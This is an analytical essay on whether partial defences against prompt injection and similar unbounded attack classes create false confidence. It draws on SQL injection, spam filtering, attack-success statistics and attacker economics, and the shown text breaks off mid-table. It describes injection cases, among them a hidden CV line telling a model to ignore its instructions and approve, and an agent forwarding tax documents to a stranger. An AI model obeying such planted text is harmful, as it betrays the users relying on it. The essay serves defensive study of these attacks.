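# Whether partial defences against endless kinds of attack create false confidence

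## What is a partial mitigation, and when is a class of attacks unbounded?

In computer security, a partial mitigation is a defence that lowers the rate or the harm of successful attacks but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Spam filters and antivirus programs, for example, catch a great deal, but anyone can still send an email or write a program. Most defences that protect AI systems against hostile text are also partial mitigations. Such defences can do real good, but the worry is that owners will come to think of a partly defended system as safe and give it money, files or authority that they would otherwise have withheld.

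A weakness is a general kind of flaw in how a system works. Weaknesses "can become vulnerabilities", according to the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly ranking from MITRE, which catalogues such flaws. A vulnerability is one instance of the flaw in one product. An attack is an attempt to exploit a weakness, and an attack class is the set of all attacks that exploit the same weakness. A complete fix is a change that, when correctly applied, makes every attack in the class impossible.

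### SQL injection, a weakness with a complete fix

Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for software developers, gives a typical example of vulnerable code. The program looks up an account balance by joining the developer's fixed command to whatever the visitor typed in the customer name box. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL there. The database receives a single string, with nothing to show where the command ends and the input begins, so it runs the fragment as part of the command. The attacker may then be able to read or alter records unrelated to the name in the box.

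One partial mitigation is to inspect what visitors type and neutralise anything that looks like SQL. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls such techniques brittle and notes that attackers can frequently get round them. The alert recommends parameterised queries instead, in which the developer writes the entire command in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and the program passes the name to the database separately. If an attacker enters SQL, the database searches for a customer with that exact text as their name and finds nobody.

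The fix works without recognising attacks. Filters miss some malicious fragments because there are endless ways to write them, but with the fix the database never runs the visitor's text, so the number of variants doesn't matter. An attack class can therefore have a complete fix even if it is unbounded, meaning that attackers can vary it without end and blocking known examples never exhausts it. Endless variety is a lasting problem only where defenders have no better method than recognising attacks.

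Even a complete fix has limits. Placeholders can stand for values but not for table names, column names or sort order, so for those OWASP recommends checking input against a short list of permitted entries. A fix also protects only the software that uses it. The popular database MySQL has supported placeholders since 2004, yet twenty years later CISA and the FBI were responding to a campaign that had used SQL injection against a file-transfer product and hit thousands of organisations. MITRE's 2025 ranking of software weaknesses puts SQL injection second. Its *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights*, which covers 39,080 vulnerability records, reports almost 1,000 more for SQL injection than the year before, though part of that rise reflects an increase in records overall.

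The telephone network has a similar history. In his essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that in the 1960s, playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave callers free calls, because commands to the switch travelled on the same line as voices. AT&T tried partial mitigations: it changed some tones, made others more complicated and tried to keep them secret. The complete fix came in the 1980s, when a new signalling standard moved the commands to a separate channel, so tones played into a phone no longer controlled the switch.

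### How a hidden line in a CV becomes an instruction

A large language model is a program that takes in text, computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, adds one token to the text, and repeats. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser or a mailbox, to carry out multi-step tasks from general instructions.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), used the example of a recruitment system in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* to show where the analogy with SQL breaks down. The software combines each CV with the recruiter's standing instruction to score whether it meets the firm's requirements, then passes the combined text to the model. One candidate has added a line of hidden text, which a human reader would miss, telling the model to ignore its earlier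 instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request, the candidate's employment history and the candidate's order as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next. Approval is a plausible continuation of a text that contains an order to approve, and if the model produces it, the recruiter sees a recommended candidate.

This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an AI system reads and the system follows that text as an instruction. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user tries to make the model do what its developer has set it to refuse. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can enforce the distinction between them. A language model applies one operation, predicting the next token, to everything. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a conventional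 model converts a token into the same list of numbers wherever it occurs. The word "approve" therefore enters the model identically whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it, and the model has to work out from context which words are instructions.

Developers use special markers and headings to separate the system's instructions from the user's text and from retrieved documents. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful practice but denies that they make "a hard security boundary". An experiment by Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, suggests one reason. They trained a GPT-3.5 model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, then told it to ignore its own restrictions. When this override came in the user's message, the model correctly refused the forbidden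 request 99.8 per cent of the time. When the same override came from the developer, who is entitled to lift the restrictions, the model still refused 99.2 per cent of the time. Without the extra training, the model had refused 100 per cent of the time when the override came from the user and 74 per cent when it came from the developer. The training had apparently taught the model to react to the override's wording rather than its source.

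In a second experiment, on a small Llama model, placing a few harmless general remarks ahead of the developer's key instruction cut performance from 100 per cent to below 50. The trained model had been treating whatever was nearest the beginning of the text as the privileged part. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so the percentages are no guide to current products. But the experiments still show that a model can score very well on a test of separation by using a shortcut that has little to do with separation.

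### Endless wordings and endless places

Prompt injection is unbounded in its wording. Schneier wrote in 2024 that individual attacks are easy to stop once they are published, but that there are infinitely many and "no way to block them as a class". *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) makes the same point about an "endless array" of attacks, using "prompt injection" broadly enough to include jailbreaks. David C writes that a filter that looks for a known hostile phrase will miss the infinitely many ways of rephrasing it. An SQL injection attack has to use valid SQL, whereas any sentence in any human language might work against a language model.

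Prompt injection is also unbounded in where the hostile text can appear. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views web pages, clicks and types in the user's browser. The agent may encounter hostile instructions in emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages, which OpenAI calls "an effectively unbounded surface area". In OpenAI's hypothetical example, a user asks the agent to summarise unread mail, one message contains a planted instruction, and the agent forwards the user's tax documents to a stranger.

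An organisation can reduce the number of places where an attack can appear by limiting what its system reads, but nobody can reduce the number of ways to phrase one. The recruiter's program reads only CVs, so it is already in a better position than a browser agent.

### What has been proved

Two results from 2026 turn parts of this argument into mathematics. Both are narrower than their titles suggest.

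Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set a modest requirement that a model's decisions to refuse, use a tool or write to its memory should depend on what untrusted text means and not on how the writer encoded it. Any meaning has an unlimited number of encodings (paraphrases, translations, odd spellings, meaningless additions), and training can cover only a finite set of them. Nothing in the model's design ties its behaviour on encodings outside that set to its behaviour on the training examples, so good behaviour on the examples guarantees nothing about other encodings.

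The model also cannot look up who wrote each piece of text. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error in telling them apart from the model's internal representations is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sets of representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap, so the error is zero only when there is no overlap. The two sets are certain to overlap at the model's input, because instructions and data share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap deeper in the model.

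It follows that no guarantee is possible, but not that every attack works. In Pant and colleagues' own test, two small models refused the harmful requests under all five attack techniques.

The other result, from *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026), concerns filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let f(x) measure how unsafe the model's response to prompt x is, with values below a threshold τ counting as safe, and let D(x) be the rewritten prompt. Ideally, D would leave safe prompts unchanged, rewrite similar prompts in similar ways (continuity), and keep f(D(x)) below τ for every x, but it cannot do all three. Suppose safe prompts get closer and closer to a borderline prompt z, where f(z) = τ. The filter leaves each of them unchanged, so by continuity it must leave z unchanged too, which means f(D(z)) = τ and is not below the threshold.

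The proof is sound and computer-checked, but it establishes only that a borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through as well, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises steeply enough near the border. The theorem does not cover a filter that simply blocks a prompt, because such a filter is not continuous. It also does not cover training or changes to the model's design.

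Pant and colleagues likewise exempt designs that enforce separation by construction, and they name ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE applies a fixed mathematical rotation to every token that comes from data, so that "approve" in a CV no longer looks like "approve" in an instruction. On one benchmark, Zverev and colleagues found that ASIDE reduced the average attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the attack reached its goal) from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent in models they had given no safety training.

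*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that does better by adjusting how much weight each part of the model gives to untrusted text. In its tests on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the strongest attacker without access to the model's internals reached 97 per cent of its goals without the defence and 10 per cent with it. An attacker with full access still succeeded in half of the test cases, using about three times as much computation. So a design can fall outside the impossibility proofs and still be only a partial mitigation.

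Any stronger claim rests on expert judgement. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries did SQL injection. OpenAI also considers a full solution unlikely, although it sells a browser agent and has a commercial interest in saying otherwise. Schneier and Raghavan call the problem unsolvable and rule out general safeguards for today's models, but they also write that they do not know whether anyone could build an immune model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel. In a 2024 essay, Schneier predicted that some researcher will one day separate the paths for commands and input. These views suggest that there is no complete fix now and that whether there can be one is an open question.

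### Missed attacks and false alarms

When the only defence is a filter that screens for attacks, it lets some attacks through (false negatives) and blocks some harmless items (false positives). In an invented example, a firm receives 10,000 documents, 100 of which carry hostile text, and can run its filter at either of two settings.

| Setting | Hostile, blocked | Hostile, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, blocked (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
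|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 | 5 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 495 | 9,405 |

The strict setting stops four more attacks than the lenient one but also blocks 396 more harmless documents. Even at the lenient setting, which blocks only 1 per cent of harmless documents, just over half of the blocked documents are harmless, because harmless documents are far more common than attacks. Staff who keep finding good CVs among the rejected documents will press for a looser filter, which will let more attacks through.

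The table also covers only one batch. An attacker who learns which five documents got through can write the next hundred to resemble them. This is why the programmer Simon Willison, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), put little trust in protection that works 99 per cent of the time.

### False confidence

False confidence requires both a belief that a system is safer than it is and a decision based on that belief.

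Three hypothetical recruitment firms use the same filter, and a hidden instruction in a CV gets past it at all three. At the first firm, staff read every CV the model recommends because they know the filter misses some attacks, so they lose a few minutes. The second firm has a realistic estimate of how often attacks get through. It judges an occasional undeserved interview to be a smaller loss than the staff time needed for checking, and lets the system send invitations unchecked. It accepts *residual risk*, which NIST, the US standards body, defines as the portion of risk left after security measures are in place. The third firm believes the filter stops prompt injection, so it lets the system send invitations and also gives it access to personnel files. Only the third firm has false confidence, and it stands to lose the most from the same attack.

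In practice, accepted residual risk and false confidence can be hard to tell apart. A firm may say it accepts the residual risk while believing that one attack in ten thousand succeeds, when the true figure is one in twenty. If it would have refused the risk at one in twenty, it had false confidence. Another firm may wrongly believe its filter is perfect, but if it would have granted the same access with no filter, the belief didn't affect its decision. A breach alone therefore cannot show that false confidence was the cause, because that depends on what the firm believed and what it would have decided had it known the true rate.

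## Is a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks worth having?

Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, called a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks "no good". He was writing about proposals to guard one language model with another, for example by having the second model reject any incoming text that resembles an injection. Willison (2025) returned to the question in a short note because people kept telling him that no security fix works every time, so 99 per cent is still worth having.

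### Willison's argument and the reply to it

Willison begins with SQL injection, which parameterised queries fix completely. If programmers forget to use one somewhere, they know exactly what to change, and the change restores full protection. He concludes that it is reasonable to expect a correctly applied fix to work every time.

Willison then argues that an attacker will look for the one input in a hundred that gets through and send it again, whereas a machine part that fails at random one time in a hundred may be serviceable. "If there is a 1% gap in your protection they will find it", he writes. Anyone who can type English can join the search, and people soon adapt each other's discoveries. Defenders cannot check that they have closed the gap, because nobody fully understands what a large language model can do.

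The comparison with SQL supports only part of this. It shows that programmers who can have a complete fix should not settle for a filter. A program also contains a finite number of database queries, so repairing one after a failure brings the program closer to safety, whereas updating a filter to recognise one more injection leaves as many unrecognised as before. But the comparison cannot show that a filter is worthless where no complete fix exists, and none exists for prompt injection.

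Willison himself allows in his 2022 essay that for some applications "maybe 95% effective mitigations are good enough". He asks whether anyone really cares if a user types something malicious and privately gets a strange answer. He suggests putting a human in the loop where the consequences could be dangerous, and he thinks some systems perhaps should not exist until there is a robust solution. So even on his view, the value of a defence that stops 99 per cent of attacks depends partly on how much harm the other 1 per cent can do.

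His opponents could also make a better argument than the one he reports. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, examined the traditional rule that a defender must block every possible attack. If the rule held for everybody, blocking all attacks but one would be no better than blocking none, and almost every security measure in use would be worthless. Yet most internet users ignore most security precautions and are not regularly harmed.

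Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that the rule applies only to an attacker who keeps trying until something works. When he wrote, there were two billion internet users and far fewer attackers. Even two million attackers would each have had a thousand users to target. So whether an attacker finds the 1 per cent gap depends on how many attempts they make and how much effort or money each one takes.

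### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the chances of the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attacker facing a filter that misses 1 per cent of attacks has a 10 per cent chance of getting through within ten attempts, an even chance within 69, a 63 per cent chance within 100 and a 95 per cent chance within 300. If the filter misses only one attack in a thousand, the attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance, about ten times as many. The extra work matters a great deal if each attempt takes an hour or risks arrest, but very little if a script can make ten thousand attempts overnight.

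This section uses published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, only to check the formula's arithmetic against a real system. For the later Opus 5, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives attack success rates of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts, on a different benchmark.

The security firm Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with attacks from a public competition and measured success after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The rates were 4.7, 33.6 and 63.0 per cent, according to Anthropic's chart, which Willison (2025) transcribed in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, according to the test report that Anthropic published with Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025)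 describes the competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated settings, one of them an assistant with access to patients' medical records, and more than 60,000 attempts succeeded.

With p at 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts a 38 per cent chance of success within ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance within a hundred. The first figure is slightly too high and the second is far too high, probably because 4.7 per cent is an average over scenarios of very different difficulty. The attacker succeeds early in the easy scenarios, so later attempts can add successes only in the hard ones, where the chance of success is well below average.

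A simple invented model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of scenarios and no chance in the other 37 per cent. A single attempt then succeeds 4.7 per cent of the time (0.63 × 7.5). Ten attempts break 54 per cent of the vulnerable scenarios, or 34 per cent of all scenarios, and a hundred break nearly all the vulnerable ones.

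| Attempts | Equal difficulty (formula) | Two levels of difficulty (invented) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The fit is close, but three measurements cannot establish that there are exactly two levels of difficulty. A gradual spread from easy to hard could fit as well. If 37 per cent of scenarios are immune, an attacker gains nothing by making a thousand attempts instead of a hundred, but if those scenarios are only hard, the success rate keeps rising with more attempts. Similar attempts would also hold the measured rate down, since they tend to fail together.

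*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) independently supports the explanation based on difficulty. For each jailbreak prompt in its data, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires. The average of that chance over many prompts of unequal difficulty can shrink much more slowly.

Even an attacker that refines its attacks as it goes can do worse than the formula predicts. Anthropic tested an automated attacker of this kind on coding tasks. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, the attacker succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time with one attempt and 10.0 per cent of the time with 200, while the formula predicts 45 per cent for 200 attempts. Here too, the spread of difficulty seems to have outweighed any benefit from learning.

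This should give little comfort to a deployer, who runs one system rather than an average of many scenarios. In the invented model, an attacker with a hundred attempts has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of breaching a vulnerable system and no chance of breaching an immune one. No system in the model has a 63 per cent chance of being breached, and a deployer who knows only the published average cannot tell which kind it has.

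### Adding a second filter

Deployers who find one filter insufficient often add another. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks will together miss only 1 per cent if the second also misses 10 per cent of the attacks that get past the first. But those attacks are not a random sample. They may well have got through because they are hard to recognise, in which case the second filter will probably miss more than 10 per cent of them.

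Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hostile documents are in a language that neither filter's training covered, and both filters miss all 50. Each filter also misses 50 of the other 950, but these failures are independent, so only two or three of the 950 get past both. In total, about 53 documents, or 5.3 per cent, get through, although either filter tested alone would still miss 10 per cent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same set of attacks, the share that both miss is

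p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. It is 0 when the failures are independent, and for two equally good filters it is 1 when they miss exactly the same attacks. With both miss rates at 10 per cent, the formula reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the joint miss rate rises from 1 per cent when ρ is 0 to 10 per cent when ρ is 1. In the example with the unfamiliar language, ρ is about 0.47. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second filter but does not eliminate it. In the example, the second filter still catches 47 of the 100 documents that the first misses.

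Real checks on AI agents behave in a similar way. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, used 560 harmful actions to test several methods of screening an agent's actions before they take effect. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the harmful actions. If their failures had been independent, 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2 per cent did.

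Yang also paired one such judge with 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The rules were the weaker screen on their own, missing 13.4 per cent, but this pair missed only 1.3 per cent, about what you would expect if their misses were independent. A deployer who chose the second layer by its individual score would have picked another judge and missed four times as many actions.

In the same study, Yang found that adding a pack of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule set's own miss rate by a fifth. But any three of the four judges, working together, had already caught every action that the pack newly caught, so the pack made the combined system no safer.

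Similar defences fail together because they share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Language models also share weaknesses. In the competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks developed against one model often worked on others, particularly models from the same developer.

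Similarity may not be the whole explanation, though. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards one at a time and compared which harmful requests got past each. No two safeguards had measurably more overlap than two separate runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard. Some requests seem to be easier to get answered, with or without a safeguard.

Two filters can share a gap even if their failures are independent, and an attacker who finds the gap can send only attacks that pass through it. In the example of the 1,000 documents, an attacker who learns about the unfamiliar language will write every document in that language, and the joint miss rate will rise from 5.3 to 100 per cent. Yang tested rules plus a judge on a fixed collection of harmful actions, and warns deployers not to treat the favourable result as protection against such an attacker.

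Extra layers of defence can still help when the attacker adapts. In its own tests of Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker a hundred attempts in each environment. New safeguards around the model reduced the attack success rate from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. The only sound way to measure how much a second layer helps is to attack the whole system with and without it, as Anthropic did.

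### Attackers who have to make a profit

The attacker considered so far keeps trying as long as there is some chance of success. But most internet criminals have to cover their costs, which can make a partial defence much more valuable than its miss rate suggests. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) used this idea to explain why most people with weak passwords and unpatched computers come to no harm in a given year.

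They consider an attacker who goes after N users at once. Let pᵢ be the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ what the attacker would gain from that user, and C(N) the cost of reaching all N. Let s be the chance that somebody else, such as the user's bank, stops the fraud afterwards. The attack pays only if

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) > C(N).

A rational attacker doesn't launch an attack that costs more than it is expected to bring in, so even users who would have fallen for it escape. Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a bank password, which is weak but unprofitable to guess on a large scale. If 1 per cent of users do this, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1 per cent of them and the bank username for 1 per cent of those, an attacker gets into one account for every million users attacked. If a hundred criminals have the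 same idea, they all get into the same account and have to share what is in it.

A filter that misses some attacks can still make attacking unprofitable. Suppose 10,000 people use an email agent, and a criminal sends each of them a message containing a planted instruction. Without a filter, one message in ten succeeds and each success brings in £5. The campaign costs £1,000, leaving a profit of £4,000. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the messages that would have succeeded leaves ten successes, worth £50 in all. The campaign now loses £950, so the criminal has no reason to run it. The filter has then protected all 10,000 people, including the ten whose agents would have let the message through. A similar calculation applies to bulk spam.

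Suppose one of the 10,000 is a finance director, and an attacker could make £500,000 through her agent. Each message takes £50 of work to research and write. If her agent is no harder to fool than the average, one message in a thousand gets past the filter and succeeds, so the attacker can expect to spend £50,000 to gain £500,000. The filter makes the attack slower and more expensive, but the attack is still very profitable.

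Florêncio and Herley state that their model leaves out attackers who want one particular victim, who know the victim personally, or who act for revenge or fame. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley examined a problem such attackers face. Targeting individuals is profitable only if some people are worth far more than most and the attacker can see who they are. An attacker can easily identify a finance director from a company's website, but may struggle to tell who has an unusually valuable email archive.

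Two features of AI agents weaken the protection that Florêncio and Herley describe. The first is that many agents share the same weakness. The users Florêncio and Herley describe are careless in different ways, such as using a dog's name or a birthday as a password, so no single attack catches enough people to be profitable. But ten thousand people with the same agent behind the same filter are all vulnerable to the same attack. The second is that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic observes that one instruction planted on a public web page could compromise any agent that reads it. If the criminal in the example finds a wording that always passes the filter, the campaign is back to 1,000 successes and a profit of £4,000, before the cost of the search. The filter then protects nobody until its maker learns of the wording and blocks it.

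Attacks are also getting cheaper. Carlini and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, summarised in Vauda's *Failure got cheap*, that if AI makes it cheap to find and exploit software flaws, criminals will turn to thousands of obscure programs that were not worth the trouble before. The same reasoning applies to targeted messages. If each message costs £50 and one in a thousand succeeds, only victims worth more than £50,000 repay the expense. If AI can write an equally good message for 50p, the threshold falls to £500, and many more people become worth attacking.

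### The same filter in two deployments

Whether a filter is worth having also depends on what the system behind it can do. In the following invented cases, the same filter stops 99 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and costs each owner £15,000 a year, including the cost of false alarms.

A shop has a chat assistant that can issue vouchers. Customers try to trick it 10,000 times a year, but each success costs the shop only £10 on average, because it can cancel many of the vouchers before anyone spends them. An investment company has an agent that can make payments from its main account. The agent faces only 100 attempts a year, but one success would cost the company £50 million and bankrupt it.

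| Per year | Shop's voucher assistant | Company's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of running the system | £60,000 | £2 million |
| Expected loss without the filter | £100,000 | £50 million |
| Expected loss with the filter | £1,000 | £31.7 million |
| Cost of the filter | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Net result with the filter | gain of £44,000 | loss of £29.7 million |

The shop's expected loss is 100 successful attacks multiplied by £10. The company can go bankrupt only once, so its expected loss is £50 million multiplied by the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. That chance is 63 per cent if the attempts are independent.

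The shop should run its assistant and the company should leave its agent switched off, even though the filter reduces the shop's expected losses by £99,000 and the company's by £18.3 million. The company's saving is large only in comparison with running the agent unprotected, which nobody sensible would do. A vendor could correctly advertise the £18.3 million, but that figure is irrelevant to the company's choice between running the agent with the filter and leaving it off.

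For the company's expected loss to fall below the £2 million benefit, the chance of a successful attack within a year would have to be under 4 per cent, so the filter would have to stop about 99.96 per cent of attacks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a filter is that good, a tester would need about 7,500 attacks in a row without a single success, and the result would hold only for future attacks of the same sort. Even for a filter that good, expected loss is a doubtful guide, because by that measure a 4 per cent chance of bankruptcy is equivalent to a bill for £2 million. The shop can average its losses over thousands of vouchers, but a bankrupt company has no later years in which to recover.

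The company would do better to reduce the damage one successful attack can cause. Suppose its bank holds every payment over £1,000 until an employee has checked it, and the employee reliably stops the fraudulent ones. The 100 attacks could then cost at most £100,000 without the filter and about £1,000 with it, the same as at the shop. The filter would now be worth buying, even though it is no more accurate than before.

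### When each side is right

Willison's verdict holds for any system where one successful attack would cause a loss its owner could not bear or reverse. It also holds at lower stakes if attackers can easily keep trying without being noticed, because a small miss rate then mostly delays the first success. An attacker who has singled out a valuable victim will often be willing to wait. If a complete fix is practical, as it is for most SQL queries, there's no good reason to rely on a filter instead, however small the losses.

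People who think a 99 per cent defence is worth having are right about systems like the shop's, where losses are small and grow in proportion to the number of successful attacks. Stopping most attacks there saves most of the money. They are also right about criminals who attack in bulk for profit, as long as no single discovery lets them through everywhere at once. A filter can make these attacks unprofitable, so the criminals may give up even if it can't reliably block them.

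Owners can change some of these conditions. If the investment company could permanently block an attacker after three attempts, the same filter would leave a 3 per cent chance of a successful attack, rather than 63 per cent. Blocking an attacker is hard when the attacks arrive in emails or web pages, because the attacker can use another address.

Owners can also make the conditions worse. The shop's calculation is favourable only while its assistant can do nothing more harmful than issue vouchers. After a year of low losses, the shop might decide that the filter works and let the assistant refund card payments without limit. The filter would still stop 99 per cent of attacks, but the shop would now be running the kind of system that the investment company should have left switched off.

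## What did spam filtering achieve?

Spam filters have faced endless kinds of attack for more than twenty years, so their record shows what a partial defence can do. Sceptics about AI defences often cite that record as a warning. In *I Built a Prompt Injection Guard in 48 Hours*, Felker describes building a detector that caught nearly every attack in Felker's own tests, then missed a single sentence unlike those in its training data. Felker concluded that detecting prompt injection is an unwinnable game, like the one spam filters and antivirus programs "have been losing for decades".

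Filters have not stopped people from sending spam. In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told an audience in Davos that "Two years from now, spam will be solved", according to CBS News, in *Gates: Spam To Be Canned By 2006*. He expected the solution to come from requirements on senders rather than from filters. A stranger would have to solve a puzzle, use computing time that only a mass mailer would notice, or risk a small payment that the recipient could collect if the message was unwelcome. Strangers can still send email without doing any of these things. Digital Trends later revisited the forecast in *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* and found that whether it had come true depended on what "solved" meant. Spam still took up enormous bandwidth and storage, but people with modern filters arguably noticed much less of it.

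### How a statistical filter scores a message

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing rules that looked for individual signs of spam. Searching for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of the spam in his collection, with 1.2 per cent false positives. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. He then had a program find the signs itself, using about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones.

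The program counts how often each word occurs in the two collections. If a word occurs b times in the spam and g times in an equal number of legitimate messages, its spam probability is b/(b + 2g). A word with 200 occurrences in spam and 10 in legitimate mail scores 200/220, or 0.91. Graham doubled g to make the filter less likely to classify a message as spam, because he thought losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam.

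When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them. For two words with probabilities p and q, the combined probability is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

In Graham's mail, "promotion" scored 0.99 and "shortest" scored 0.047. A message judged only on "promotion" has a 99 per cent chance of being spam, and the filter blocks anything above 90. Adding "shortest" lowers the chance to 83 per cent, so the message gets through. Adding "sorry", which scored 0.082, lowers it to 31 per cent. All three words come from a real spam that the filter only just caught, at 90.27 per cent, using these and twelve other words.

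Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. He trained and tested it on his own mail, which makes the result look better, but he wanted every user to have a personal filter anyway. A spammer who got past one person's filter would then have learned little about the next person's. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* notes that the better of two statistical filters from 1998 had caught only 92 per cent of spam, with 1.16 per cent false positives.

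He also warned that the better a filter gets, the less often people check what it has blocked, so they are more likely to lose the rare legitimate message it blocks by mistake.

### The contest between filter and sender

Graham warned that "spam evolves", and the example above shows how it might, since two innocent words made a near-certain spam look like a probable legitimate message. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest as a game between filter and sender. The filter gains one point for each message it classifies correctly. It loses one point for each spam it lets through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the version of the game, for each legitimate message it blocks. The sender gains 20 points for each spam that gets through but loses points for every change made to disguise it. A rational sender therefore looks for the disguise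 that works and loses the fewest points, and sends the message unaltered if that disguise would lose more than 20.

An ordinary filter estimates how likely a spammer is to write the message in front of it. Dalvi and colleagues built one that works backwards as well. It identifies the spam messages that a sender would have disguised as this one, and adds their probabilities together. They tested both filters on 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results when the sender could only add words and a blocked legitimate message cost the filter 10 points:

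| Filter | Sender | Spam missed | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Does not adapt | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adapts | 481 | 2 |
| Expects disguises | Adapts | 93 | 0 |

A static test would have shown the ordinary filter catching 80 per cent of spam, but it caught none when the sender adapted. The second filter recovered everything the first had lost, but under assumptions that strongly favoured it. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's incentives and options, so the second filter was designed with the knowledge that the sender could add up to twenty words and do nothing else. When the sender could replace words with synonyms instead, the second filter missed 164 spam messages.

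The sender also had the advantage of knowing exactly how the ordinary filter worked. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume such complete knowledge, but they also give efficient methods for learning enough about certain simple filters to construct attacks, and show that the methods work on real spam data. Keeping a filter's workings secret may therefore only delay attacks.

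Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides keep responding to each other. In one setting they never settled, and the filter's score swung between two values as spammers started and stopped using the same words as disguises. Yet the filter that expected disguises beat the ordinary one in every round. Felker is right that neither side can win such a contest for good, but a defender who keeps adapting can go on stopping most of the spam.

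### One sale in twelve million messages

To find out how much spam still worked, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. The researchers ran eight of the machines that relayed orders to the others. In spam that Storm would have sent anyway, they changed the links to lead to harmless copies of the advertised websites, which recorded what visitors did but collected no card details.

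Over 26 days, they followed 347.6 million messages advertising an online pharmacy:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

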